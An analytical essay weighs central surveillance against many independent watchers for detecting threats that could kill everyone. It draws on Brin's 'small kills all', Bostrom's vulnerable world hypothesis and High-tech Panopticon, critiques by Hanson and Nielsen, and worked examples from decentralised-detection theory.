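# Central monitoring or many watchers: how to detect threats that could kill everyone

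## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

Central monitoring is an arrangement in which one authority collects observations, judges them and directs the response. Some writers on human extinction argue that once destructive technology becomes cheap, a small group might be able to kill everyone, and only a central authority that watches everything could catch the group in time. Their opponents favour distributed detection, in which many observers, under no common command, can each notice a danger and raise an alarm. Both sides want to detect catastrophic anomalies, which are rare signs, among masses of ordinary activity, that an event able to kill a large part of humanity is in preparation or under way.

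David Brin, an American science-fiction novelist who also writes about secrecy and accountability, rejects central monitoring but briefly stated the case for it in a seminar at the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies. According to the summary in the institute's *Transparent Society & Sousveillance*, Brin said that "Chinese intellectuals" argue that a pyramid-shaped society is necessary because of "small kills all", the prospect of small groups doing massive damage with new technology. On this view, nobody catches "the anomalies that kill everyone" without centralised control. Brin's *Political Totemism and the Danger of Metaphors, Part 4* describes the pyramid as a hierarchy of privilege with a super-empowered few on top. He grants that such societies are stable but calls them "stupid", and he prefers an order in which people and institutions, including the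 powerful, hold one another to account.

### Who makes the claim

The attribution is weak. The sentence comes from James Risberg's seminar summary, in which he paraphrases Brin, who was paraphrasing other people. The summary does not name those people or cite any book, article or speech of theirs.

Brin did once name a Chinese author he was answering. *Central Control over AI... and everything else* (Brin, 2018) responds to an op-ed by Feng Xiang, a law professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Brin presents Feng as arguing, among other things, that an unsupervised AI may threaten humanity's existence and that a socialist state should therefore keep AI research under tight control. But Feng's op-ed, *AI Will Spell The End Of Capitalism*, is mostly about unemployment and who owns the machines, and the dystopia he fears is a return to the misery of early industrialisation. He comes near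 the claim in one passage, where he writes that private companies should not have exclusive possession of cutting-edge technology because, as with nuclear and biochemical weapons, only "a strong and stable state" can keep society safe. That passage is about who may hold a dangerous technology, and Feng does not discuss who would notice somebody misusing it. If Brin overstated Feng's concern with extinction, he may have done the same with the people he left unnamed.

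Liu Yidong, a historian of science at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, shares much more of the worry. Liu (2020), in *科技重大风险与人类安全危机* (roughly, "Major risks of science and technology and the crisis of human security"), argues that biological weapons need no scarce raw materials, that advanced technology lets minor figures make enormous mistakes, and that no code of ethics or law binds every laboratory in some 233 countries and regions, let alone on the high seas. His remedies are mostly central: licences for scientists in high-risk fields, tracing codes on their published results, and one body of law for the whole world. But he does not claim that only a central authority can detect the danger, and one of his arguments is a problem for anyone who does, because it applies to a central inspectorate as much as to any other. He says that less able inspectors miss what abler people hide, as drug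 testers in sport miss new methods of doping.

Other parts of the argument appear separately in China. SCMP's *Chinese scientist wants a new Skynet-like system just for tracking viruses* reports that Cheng Jing, a biomedical researcher at Tsinghua, proposed an automatic national system for spotting epidemics. Ding's *The Bostrom of China?* summarises an essay in which the philosopher Zhao Tingyang calls for a new world political order to meet the risk of superintelligent machines, though the essay is not about detection. Zhang's *The ‘Three-Body Problem’, the Imperative of Survival* (2024) examines online writing that uses Liu Cixin's science-fiction trilogy to link autocracy with survival and democracy with destruction.

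The nearest thing to a full argument for the position that Brin credits to Chinese intellectuals is a working paper by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, which Xiaohu Zhu translated into Chinese as *弱势世界假设* (2018). Ćirković's *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* summarises Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis as the claim that technological development under conditions like today's will make the devastation of civilisation likely. In a foreword to the translation, Zhu calls for better global governance and better preventive policing, which means finding and stopping forbidden acts before anyone carries them out.

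Brin takes the position seriously. A 2006 post on the economics website Econlib quotes an older essay in which he concedes that a modernised "hierarchism" might suppress whatever is worrisome while letting properly vetted progress through.

### Small kills all

The phrase refers to a condition in which a small group, or one person, can destroy civilisation. Foresight Institute's *DEFEND AGAINST PHYSICAL THREATS*, a chapter of an online book, describes a trend toward this condition as fewer people are needed to cause ever greater destruction.

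Building a nuclear weapon takes special materials and a large plant, and it leaves distinctive products behind. Ordinary people have no private reason to trade in uranium or set off anything that resembles a nuclear test, so inspectors can look for a few large, unusual things and leave everyone else alone. A future biological weapon might need neither scarce materials nor a large plant. The chapter forecasts that manufacturing strands of DNA could become so cheap that somebody could print deadly proteins or cells at home, on equipment that many other people own for good reasons. The difference between harmless and lethal uses would then be at the scale of molecules, inside a small laboratory or a house. Detecting the lethal use would require looking much more closely at many more people.

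This is a forecast about where things are heading. A cheap strand of DNA becomes a weapon only once somebody has turned it into an organism that survives, spreads and kills. Governments, according to the chapter, still have the greatest capacity for deliberate abuse. The argument for central monitoring requires only that the condition might be met someday, and that it would then be too late to start building the monitor.

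### Misses, false alarms and base rates

Any detector, whether a smoke detector or an intelligence service, can fail in two ways. A miss is a real threat that raises no alarm, as when a smoke detector stays silent during a fire. A false alarm is an alarm raised when there is no threat, as when burnt toast sets off the detector. The base rate is the share of real threats among all the cases examined.

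Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a family cooks on 1,000 evenings and has a real fire on one of them, a base rate of one in a thousand. Suppose also that the detector sounds for the fire and on 20 evenings when someone burns toast. It stayed silent on 979 of the 999 harmless evenings, about 98 per cent, yet 20 of its 21 alarms were false. By the fifteenth or so, somebody takes the battery out, and the detector misses the next fire. Moving the detector into the hallway would prevent some of the false alarms, but it would also detect a slow fire later.

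Catastrophic anomalies make all of this harder. Their base rate is surely far below one in a thousand, but nobody knows what it is because there are no past cases to count. Missing one could kill everyone, which is a reason to make the detector very sensitive, but a very sensitive detector produces many false alarms. Some false alarms are themselves dangerous. In 1983, the Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles that did not exist. Foresight Institute recounts that the officer Stanislav Petrov chose to disregard the warning.

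### Four functions inside the word "control"

Petrov's case also shows that detecting a danger and interpreting it are different jobs, since machinery did the detecting and Petrov did the interpreting. In Brin's report of the claim, "control" covers at least four jobs, each of which can be central or distributed regardless of how the others are arranged.

| Function | What it settles | A central form | A distributed form |
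|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Who notices? | A state network of cameras and instruments | Anyone who happens to be near |
| Pooling | Where do the reports meet? | One closed database | Several registers that share entries |
| Judging | Who decides that an alarm is real? | One office | Many analysts with access to the same evidence |
| Acting | Who stops it? | One force | Each laboratory, firm or town on its own premises |

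A city's fire service combines distributed sensing with central acting. Anyone can report a fire, so sensing is about as distributed as it could be. One exchange takes the calls, a dispatcher there decides what to send, and one brigade goes out. Most people would find it strange to argue that, because a city needs one brigade, only the brigade may watch for smoke. Other combinations are possible, since sensing can be central and acting can be distributed. A watchman in a tower is central sensing. A sprinkler is distributed acting, because the heat in a room opens the valve in that room without anyone having to call.

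It is quite easy to make that jump when arguing about extinction. Foresight Institute argues against what it describes as the tempting remedy for "small kills all", a world government that monitors every person in contact with dangerous technology and swiftly eliminates any threat it finds. A single body would then perform all four functions. The chapter's alternative has three headings, Monitor, Detect and Defend, which correspond roughly to sensing, judging and acting. Pooling has no heading, although a good part of the dispute depends on it.

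Detecting a threat is a separate function from stopping it, so Feng's sentence about the strong state can support a claim about who should stop threats without showing who would detect them. Someone could agree that only a state has the force to shut down a weapons laboratory and still expect a technician, a supplier or a suspicious colleague to be the first to know that the laboratory exists.

### Three kinds of danger

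How hard a threat is to detect depends on whether anyone is hiding it.

A natural outbreak leaves signs even if officials cover it up, because the virus makes people ill wherever it spreads. But the first cases look like ordinary illness, and somebody has to notice that they are not. Central and distributed schemes are fairly evenly matched at this task. Cheng's national system would gather the signals automatically. The writer Robert Reid, whose proposal Foresight Institute retells, would have scientists around the world use their local knowledge to draw open "weather maps" of dangerous pathogens.

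The people who know most about an accident often have the most to lose by reporting it. Sometimes even they do not know it has happened. In 2015 Dugway Proving Ground, a US military site, sent laboratories across eight states samples of live anthrax that its staff believed had been inactivated. Accident figures also count only what somebody reported. Liu cites an American public-health report with 16 leaks from US biological laboratories in 2004, 128 in 2008 and 269 in 2010, and attributes the rise to an increase in the number of laboratories. But by his own account that number grew perhaps two- or threefold over a decade, while reported leaks rose nearly seventeenfold in six years. The laboratories may have become much more careless, but it seems at least as likely that staff had begun to report leaks that earlier staff kept to themselves. In that case, part of the rise reflects better detection.

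An adversary can study a detector and deliberately choose a method it misses, so a hundred observers who can all be fooled by the same trick are worth little more than one. Liu's doping comparison is strongest for this kind of threat. Supporters of central monitoring can also argue that secrecy keeps a plotter from learning what to avoid, an argument that does not apply to viruses. But fewer outsiders can point out when a secret monitor is looking in the wrong place.

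Evidence therefore does not carry over easily from one kind of threat to another. If local doctors spotted an outbreak before a ministry did, that would be good evidence about how to detect outbreaks, but much weaker evidence about how to detect a group of trained biologists who had spent two years avoiding any signs a doctor could notice.

### One strong claim and two weaker ones

The claim in Brin's report is that *only* central control can detect a threat able to kill everyone. In principle, one clear case in which an outsider noticed such a threat first would refute it. But no plot has come close to killing everyone, so the available cases are all smaller, and a defender can reply that extinction is different. A defender can also weaken the claim to say that central control detects such threats more reliably. That position is respectable, but one striking case can't settle it either way.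 Testing it requires comparing how often central monitoring and many watchers each miss threats and raise false alarms.

Two weaker claims often travel with the strong one and lend it plausibility.

One argument for central monitoring is that coverage must be complete. In setting out the appeal of world government, Foresight Institute observes that unless somebody can monitor the whole world effectively, there will always be pockets in which a few people can go rogue. If one group is enough to kill everyone, watching 99 per cent of laboratories still leaves that group the other 1 per cent to work in. Complete coverage may well be necessary, but that leaves open whom the observers answer to. For example, a city has people with telephones on nearly every street without any authority having posted them there. Supporters of central monitoring can fairly respond that passers-by can see smoke from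 the street but can't see into a stranger's basement, so covering every basement may require powers of entry that volunteers lack.

The other weaker claim is that somebody must pool the reports. Suppose a DNA supplier receives an odd order, a landlord finds unusual ventilation in a rented unit, and a university cannot account for a freezer. None of them has enough evidence to justify an alarm, but a person who saw all three reports might. Observers who never share what they see will miss the pattern, however many of them there are. Whoever pools the reports need not own the sensors or command the police, and several groups could do it so long as they exchange what they have.

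The strong claim could be false even if both weaker claims are true. A defender of the pyramid still has to show that only a single authority could achieve the coverage or do the pooling.

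## The argument for central monitoring, premise by premise

The fullest argument for watching everyone is in Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the published form of the working paper that Zhu translated. It compares invention to drawing balls out of an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back, because they can't un-invent a technology. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball through luck rather than wise policy.

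### Easy nukes

In his main illustration, Bostrom imagines that a nuclear bomb needs only a battery, a metal object and some glass. In fact, after the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, it turned out that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce.

Szilard would have wanted to keep this secret, but he could persuade other physicists to stop publishing only by telling them why, which would have spread the secret further. A government might have banned nuclear physics, but the students and lecturers it forced out would have speculated about the reason until some of them worked it out. Confiscating all glass would have been no easier. In the story's optimistic scenario, nihilists, extortionists and the merely curious destroy many cities, and the authorities resort to paid informants, raids on homes and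 on-the-spot execution of anyone holding forbidden materials. In the pessimistic scenario, law and order collapse altogether.

The vulnerable world hypothesis, which generalises from the story, is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless it leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing illegal things, even things that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes. The world has no reliable way of solving global coordination problems. And people's motives vary so widely that there are always a few, the apocalyptic residual, who would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it.

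"Devastation" here means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. Either would be well short of extinction, so the hypothesis could be true even if no small group could ever kill everyone.

The bomb made of glass is a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology so destructive and so easy to use that, in the semi-anarchic condition, the apocalyptic residual would almost certainly devastate civilisation with it. Greater destructiveness can make up for less ease of use, and vice versa. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive. But if they could spend that year making a pathogen that kills billions after a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years.

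He also describes vulnerabilities in which states have reason to strike first, millions of people each do a little damage, or an experiment goes catastrophically wrong. Monitoring individuals more closely is less central to addressing these, and it might even worsen conflict between states, because the bloodiest wars have depended on governments that were good at controlling their own populations. The case for monitoring everyone therefore depends mainly on Type-1 vulnerabilities.

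### The seven premises

Bostrom does not number his steps, but the argument about Type-1 vulnerabilities runs roughly as follows.

1. Somebody may discover a technology that lets a small group devastate civilisation.
2. Some people would use it.
3. The threat of punishment would not stop all of them.
4. Nobody could keep the knowledge and the materials out of their hands.
5. One success would be too many.
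6. So somebody must intercept attempts almost without fail, everywhere.
7. So states need near-total surveillance, and some form of global governance must bind the states that refuse.

### Is there such a technology to discover?

The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a blog post about Bostrom's working paper, doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable. People in the technology industry often warn that small groups can do more and more damage with guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, hacking and financial crashes. Hanson had not yet seen a data series showing such a trend for any of these. He later added a 2012 claim by Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, that a person working alone can kill no more people today than 2,000 years ago. He also added a remark by Anders Sandberg, a researcher on catastrophic risk, who reported that an index of the theoretical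 lethality of weapons climbs steeply up to the hydrogen bomb. But an AK-47 rifle and a nuclear weapon are about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large support teams. Sandberg had found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do.

Kelly's claim looks too strong, since one pilot can now fly a full airliner into the ground. Sandberg's is more careful, although a commenter on Hanson's post pointed out that a thief does not pay what it cost to build the weapon. Even a flat trend would not refute the premise, because what people did with old technologies doesn't show what the next one will allow. But a flat trend would remove one reason to expect the black ball soon.

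In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen gives reasons not to trust the feeling that there can't be a simple way to wreck the planet. One is that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, said as an expert in explosives that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen also answers the argument that if such a simple way existed, it would have happened by accident long ago. He replies that random natural processes have produced only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations of matter, but a person who understands the material can go straight to the dangerous ones.

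Nielsen imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands made of magnesium grains, each with a thin coating of oxide. Nobody there has ever seen a fire, because carbon dioxide smothers flames. Then somebody learns enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and a strong spark. Burning magnesium is hot enough to strip oxygen from carbon dioxide, so the fire sustains itself and spreads across the sands. Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry, but the example shows how a civilisation could be one discovery away from ruin and have no reason to suspect it.

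Nielsen also names a rough opposite of Bostrom's hypothesis, the Friendly World Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, humanity is extremely unlikely ever to reach capabilities that make its end nearly inevitable, even if humanity stays semi-anarchic. He sees the two as ends of a continuum. He says he took the friendly view for granted for most of his life and that many technology enthusiasts still treat it as obvious, but that he has come to doubt it. Nobody can settle the matter by experiment in advance, because both hypotheses concern every technology anyone might ever invent. Bostrom says it is an open question whether his hypothesis is true, and adds only that it would be unreasonable to be confident it is false. That seems right, and it is enough to support a premise worded with "may".

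People who accept the premise can still try to prevent a black ball from being drawn. Ćirković objects that the urn makes invention look random, when engineers could map possible technologies in advance and avoid the dangerous ones. He gives the example of a good mechanic, who knows how a car's parts fit together and which ones tend to fail, so a breakdown that baffles the owner is routine to him. Bostrom goes some way towards this when he recommends slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, which he calls differential technological development. But a map of the dangerous technologies would also be very useful to anyone who wanted to build them.

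### Who would use it?

Hardly anyone wants to kill millions of people. Terrorists usually want something specific, such as territory or the release of prisoners, and governments can sometimes bargain with them. People who want destruction for its own sake are much rarer, and they may have trouble recruiting anyone competent. To cause a catastrophe, a person or group needs both the desire to do it and the skill.

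Bostrom replies that the world is large. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the undeterrable part of the apocalyptic residual, though he cites no study for the number. He lists motives such as ideological hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion and curiosity about what would happen. He points to malicious hackers, some of whom have cut off city services for ransom, but grants that far fewer people would use a nuclear weapon. He also notes that al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, both tried to get nuclear and biological weapons. And once one person had destroyed a city, everyone else with a grievance would know it could be done.

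This is persuasive for cities but less so for threats that kill everyone, because most of those motives require survivors. An extortionist needs somebody left to pay, and most ideologues want their own side to survive and rule. Bostrom's estimate of one in a million is for people who would each destroy a city. The share who would knowingly release a pathogen that kills their own families must be smaller, perhaps by a lot, but it is probably not zero. Others might release one because they wrongly believed that they and their followers would be spared.

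Another objection is that people have become less violent towards one another over the past four centuries, even though science has given individuals much more power. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, takes this seriously as evidence that norms and institutions can increase what he calls the supply of safety faster than technology increases the danger. Perhaps the apocalyptic residual is shrinking as well.

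Bostrom argues that shrinking the residual would help surprisingly little. Halving it would cut the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by perhaps 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many destructive people a given technology would require. It might take a thousand, each destroying a city, or it might take one. Halving the number of such people saves civilisation only if the number required lies between the old total and the new one. Suppose the number required is equally likely to fall anywhere on a scale that rises by factors of ten. A factor of two covers about 0.3 of a step, which is 10 per cent of a three-step scale and 5 per cent of a six-step scale. Bostrom doesn't offer much defence of this even spread, on which the reasoning depends, but some spread of this kind seems fair when nobody knows what the technology is.

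If surveillance led to tyranny, it could also enlarge the residual it was meant to catch. Ćirković suggests that totalitarian government radicalises a significant part of the residual. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. His evidence is mostly the novel, along with scholarship on totalitarian movements, so the effect is better treated as a possibility to investigate than as established.

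Punishment can't frighten somebody who expects to die in the attack, and if a plot kills everyone, nobody is left to punish the plotters. Bostrom is surely right that deterrence fails against some people even if they are certain to be caught. But in his five-person example, four people besides the ringleader have to keep quiet for a year, and the fear of prison or the offer of a reward might persuade one of them to talk. The premise is therefore strongest for a person who works alone.

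### Could anyone withhold the means, or make the weapon harmless?

Bostrom accepts that restricting materials such as uranium is an excellent way to deal with some threats. Restricting materials fails when the ingredients are already as widely available as glass and batteries. Restricting knowledge fails because somebody else can rediscover what the censor has suppressed.

Bostrom thinks partial restrictions are worthwhile in biology. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that laboratories and amateurs would not own synthesis machines. Governments could license amateur biologists and check the backgrounds of people who work in certain laboratories. In its first years, a new technology may also be usable only by specialists with the right equipment, and vetting them would gain time. Bostrom's objection to relying on such measures is that each covers only some of the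 possible black balls, and perhaps only for a while. That is a good objection if the aim is to protect against any invention, but it has less force if a government is worried about pathogens in particular.

Protective technology could also make central monitoring unnecessary. If vaccines, masks and filtered air were good enough, a released pathogen would infect few people, and nobody would need to know in advance who was planning to release it. Bostrom accepts that a vulnerability closes once people can stop the damage at a reasonable cost, but he doubts that protection will always arrive in time or that it exists for every weapon. There may never be an adequate defence against nuclear explosions, for example.

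Nielsen adds that no technology is ruinous by itself. A pathogen that would devastate one population may do little harm to another that is already immune, and the danger from missiles depends on whether a missile shield was built first. But he thinks there may be "dominant" recipes for ruin, which would be extremely hard to defend against, no matter what else people had invented. He gives two examples, of which he finds only the first implausible: a cheap way to make a large black hole on the Earth's surface, and self-replicating machines that consume their surroundings.

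So protective technology weakens the argument for central monitoring most in the case of biological weapons, which many people consider the most imminent threat. But the technology has to be deployed in time, since a vaccine doesn't protect people until they have received it.

### How reliable would interception have to be?

If a single release could kill billions, monitoring would have to stop every attempt, and a simple calculation shows roughly how reliable it would need to be. Suppose that one person in a million, or 8,000 people in a world of about 8 billion, each makes one attempt, that any attempt nobody intercepts succeeds, and that the system misses each attempt independently with probability *p*. The chance that all 8,000 fail is (1 − *p*) to the power of 8,000. To keep the risk of a catastrophe under 1 per cent, that chance must be at least 0.99, so *p* can be no more than about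 1.3 in a million.

| Number of attempts | Highest tolerable chance of missing each one |
|---|---|
| 8,000 | about 1.3 in a million |
| 800 | about 1.3 in 100,000 |
| 10 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 100 |

No police force comes close to the standard in the top row. Even a system that stopped 9,999 of every 10,000 attempts would have a 55 per cent chance of letting at least one through if there were 8,000 attempts. The bottom rows are much less demanding. The dispute about motives therefore matters a great deal. If 8,000 people would try to kill everyone, rather than ten, the system's failure rate must be about 800 times lower for the same overall risk.

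Coverage matters even more than quality. If 1 per cent of the 8,000 live outside the system, 80 attempts go unwatched, and no improvement inside the system affects them. If, more realistically, most such people are incompetent and only one unwatched attempt in a hundred would work, the tolerable miss rate within the system would be about 1.3 in 10,000 attempts. But there would still be a 55 per cent chance that at least one of the 80 people outside it would succeed.

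The calculation assumes there will only ever be 8,000 attempts. If there were 8,000 every year, and the system held the risk to 1 per cent a year, the chance of surviving a century would be only about 37 per cent. The calculation also assumes that misses are independent, but if one person found a way past the monitors, thousands of others could use it.

The doomsday pathogen imposes these severe requirements, but not every Type-1 vulnerability does. If nukes were easy to make, a system that stopped 99 per cent of 8,000 attempts would still leave 80 cities destroyed and, at a million deaths each, 80 million people dead. That would be appalling, but it is about 1 per cent of humanity, well below the 15 per cent in Bostrom's definition of devastation. The demand for near-perfect interception therefore depends on a narrower and more speculative threat than easy nukes, his best-known example.

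### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what very intensive surveillance could look like. The original Panopticon was Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard could observe any inmate at any time. In Bostrom's version, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. He gave the tag an Orwellian name to remind readers how else a government might use it.

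The tag continuously sends encrypted video and sound to computers, which classify what the wearer's hands are doing and what objects are nearby. If something looks suspicious, the feed goes to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or can send an inspector, a drone or armed police. People may take the tag off only in places with enough sensors of their own. Software blurs intimate parts of the body and can hide faces until investigators need them. Both machines and people watch the officers for abuse.

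He says that if the cost fell to US$140 per person per year, the system could monitor the whole world for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. He gives no breakdown of the cost, and whether the percentage is right depends on how GDP is measured. For the 2019 population of about 7.7 billion, the system would have cost roughly US$1.08 trillion a year. That was about 1.2 per cent of world GDP at market exchange rates (around US$88 trillion), but about 0.8 per cent at purchasing-power parity (around US$135 trillion), which adjusts for the fact that a dollar buys more in poor countries.

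So the claim was true on one measure and slightly false on the other. Market exchange rates seem better for estimating the cost of cameras and chips, which sell at world prices, while purchasing-power parity seems better for the wages of local officers. By the mid-2020s, growth and inflation had brought the market-rate figure down to about 1 per cent. The discrepancy doesn't weaken the argument much, because Bostrom's point is that a rich world could afford the system, and he thinks it might pay for itself by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime.

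The average of US$140 a head would be a large part of the whole economy in the poorest countries, where annual output is a few hundred dollars a head. Since the system has to cover everyone, richer countries would have to pay for it there. The cost also depends on how often the software flags innocent people, because every false alarm takes up an officer's time.

Even if surveillance were cheap, some states would not want it. Some might refuse because their constitutions protect privacy. Bostrom compares such a state, however well run in other ways, to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists, because its neighbours would bear the consequences of an attack launched from its territory. The argument therefore requires global governance, meaning some institution or power that can make these states comply.

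### Why not wait until the danger appears?

Bostrom argues against postponing the Panopticon until there is a real black ball to guard against, because by then there may be no time to build it. A laboratory could publish a result, and a week later a blogger could explain how anyone could use it to cause mass destruction. The warning might be a matter of days or hours, whereas a reliable surveillance system would take many years to build, plus years to win political support. International agreement could be slower still. Everyone accepted during the Cold War that nuclear weapons might destroy the northern hemisphere, yet decades of effort achieved only limited disarmament.

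He suggests that states could build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off. He admits that this risks "turnkey totalitarianism", in which a later government finds the system ready to use.

The timing argument is strong if anyone can use the discovery on the day it appears. It is weaker if only a few specialists can use the technology in its early years, as Bostrom expects in some cases, because governments can watch those specialists first. Political support is also a problem. Bostrom says that after easy nukes had ruined a few cities, the public might accept locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, and would support a Panopticon too. But if the first attack would kill billions, the system would have to exist before any attack had happened, when it would be hardest to justify to voters.

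Hanson worries that reasoning from extreme but unlikely scenarios makes bad policy, just as lawyers say that bad cases make bad law. For every unlikely disaster that more government would prevent, somebody can describe another that more government would cause, and it is very hard to weigh the two.

### What Bostrom leaves open

Bostrom says his argument provides a reason in favour of stronger surveillance and global governance, and that the reason's strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true. He mentions several other reasons that might outweigh it, including that surveillance could be used to protect despots and that a world government could be a single point of failure, but he gives no overall verdict on whether the world should build the Panopticon. He acknowledges that he says almost nothing about the downsides, and explains that people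 already know them well. Hanson objects that if it is worth looking for unnoticed benefits of governance, it is worth looking just as hard for unnoticed harms.

Critics sometimes attribute a stronger position to Bostrom than he holds. A commenter on *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, corrects one such reading by replying that Bostrom says mass surveillance would be necessary if a biological black ball were so powerful that one malicious use could kill billions. This still slightly overstates his position, because in that passage he asks every state for continuous surveillance or, in brackets, any other mechanism that would prevent malicious use with virtually perfect reliability.

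### Coverage without a single command

Those brackets matter for the claim that only central control can catch a threat to everyone. Even if all the premises about the danger are true, Bostrom's argument supports only the need for complete coverage and extreme reliability, and a single command is at most one way to meet that need.

His own design is less centralised than the name "Panopticon" suggests. Each state polices its own territory, and the global institution exists to make sure every state does so, which it could do without seeing any of the footage. In a note, he describes a version in which ordinary people judge first. The software removes identifying details from a suspicious feed and sends it to 100 randomly chosen citizens. The authorities receive the original only if at least ten of the citizens think it deserves a closer look. He also considers designs in which several independent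 parties must give permission before the system can operate. Nielsen goes further. He calls surveillance a more natural monopoly than computing, but he observes that existing surveillance agencies rarely face competition or share the work among bodies with different motives, and he sees this as an easy opportunity for improvement.

Using more than one system might even be the more plausible way to reach the required reliability. Building a single system that misses only 1.3 attempts in a million looks hopeless. If two systems each missed one attempt in 1,000, and their misses were independent, only one attempt in a million would get past both, which is just good enough. But independence is a very demanding condition, and real observers may not come close to meeting it.

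A defender of central command needs a further premise, and the best candidate is probably the need for secrecy. Watchers must know what to look for, but if the sign of a bomb is a battery, some metal and some glass in a certain arrangement, then telling the public what to report also tells them how to build one. This is Szilard's dilemma again, with neighbours and shopkeepers in place of physicists, and it is a serious problem for any scheme that relies on everyone to keep watch.

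But the Panopticon would also give its watchers dangerous knowledge. Bostrom's monitoring stations are vast office complexes staffed day and night, and an officer who can recognise the forbidden arrangement on a screen can also assemble it at home. The operators could hide the description of the arrangement inside the software and tell the officers only that something needs checking. But they could give the same sealed software to many separate watchers, who would know no more than the officers.

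## What the mathematics of detection shows

Sealed software would let many separate watchers recognise the same danger as a central office, but each would still see less than the office, which is a real disadvantage. A centre that holds all the raw data and processes them perfectly never does worse than observers who send in summaries, because it could write the same summaries itself and apply the same rule to them. If the summaries leave out something useful, the centre does better.

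The proof depends on four assumptions, and no real monitor meets all of them. The centre must have the same data as the observers and unlimited attention to give that data. The reports it receives must be honest, and whoever judges them must judge well.

### What a centre loses by hearing only summaries

Engineers have studied this problem since 1981 under the name "decentralised detection". Tsitsiklis's survey of the field, *Decentralized Detection*, credits Tenney and Sandell with the first study. In the standard model, several sensors each observe something and send one of a few possible messages to a fusion centre, which decides which of several hypotheses is true. The original application was radar. *Wireless Sensors in Distributed Detection Applications* (Chamberland and Veeravalli, 2007) explains that sending data cost so much at the time that designers had each site compress its readings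 first.

Despite its name, this model distributes only the sensing and some preliminary judging. The sensors follow rules designed for the whole group, and one fusion centre pools their messages and makes the final judgement, so the model does not describe watchers under no common command.

Viswanathan and Varshney (1997) write in *Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors* that good processing at the sensors can keep the loss from summarising small. They add that distributed processing needs less bandwidth, costs less, is more reliable and may respond better when background conditions change quickly.

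In one important case, the centre loses no useful information if sensors send summaries instead of raw observations. This is when the observations are conditionally independent, which means that once you know whether the threat is real, one observer's reading gives no further information about another's. Each sensor can then calculate and send just two numbers, the probability of its observation if the threat is real and the probability if it is not. Tsitsiklis points out that these likelihoods contain everything in the observation that bears on the decision.

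But the camera can calculate those numbers only for a threat that somebody has already described. If somebody thinks of a new kind of threat next year, an office that has only the numbers can't go back and search the film for it. That is a fair argument for keeping raw data, although the cameras' owners could keep it just as well as the office could.

Attention is also limited. Chamberland and Veeravalli consider a fusion centre that can receive only a fixed number of bits, so it must choose between detailed reports from a few sensors and yes-or-no reports from many. For a large network of similar, independent sensors, yes-or-no reports are best whenever one bit can carry more than half of the useful information in an observation. This condition holds for a known signal in Gaussian noise. If the signal is very faint, one bit carries about 64 per cent (2/π) of that information. So if a detailed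 report takes ten bits, a centre that can receive 1,000 bits can have either 100 detailed reports or 1,000 yes-or-no reports that are worth about 640 detailed ones.

How the reports travel also matters. If every observer reports directly to the centre, the chance of error falls exponentially as the number of observers grows. In a chain, each observer combines her own observation with a yes or no from the person before her, then passes a yes or no to the person after. For two observers, a chain is at least as good as having both report to a centre with no observations of its own. But if there is a limit to how convincing any single observation can be, Tsitsiklis reports that the chance of error at the end of the chain never falls below some fixed level, however long the chain. Roughly speaking, a bare "yes" doesn't show how strong the evidence behind it was, so nobody further along can weigh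 it properly. In some cases, allowing a third message removes this minimum. These results are a problem for a pyramid in which each level passes only a verdict up to the next.

The assumption that the centre has the same data as the observers may be the least realistic of the four. A technician who notices that a colleague has become secretive has not written it down and may not want to tell the police. Cameras everywhere would record some of what he saw, but not what he knows about how his colleague used to behave.

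### Ten weak observers and one strong one

Suppose one central detector misses 5 per cent of real threats and gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of harmless cases. Suppose also that ten independent observers each miss 40 per cent of threats and have the same false-alarm rate as the central detector. All the numbers in these examples are invented.

The chance that all ten miss a threat is 0.4 to the power of 10, or about 0.01 per cent. If any one of them can raise the alarm, the central detector misses nearly 500 times as many threats as the group. But the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6 per cent. This chance falls quickly if several observers must agree.

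| Rule | Threats missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One central detector | 5% | 1% |
| Any one of the ten | 0.01% | 9.6% |
| Two of the ten | 0.17% | 0.43% |
| Three of the ten | 1.2% | 0.011% |
| Four of the ten | 5.5% | 0.0002% |

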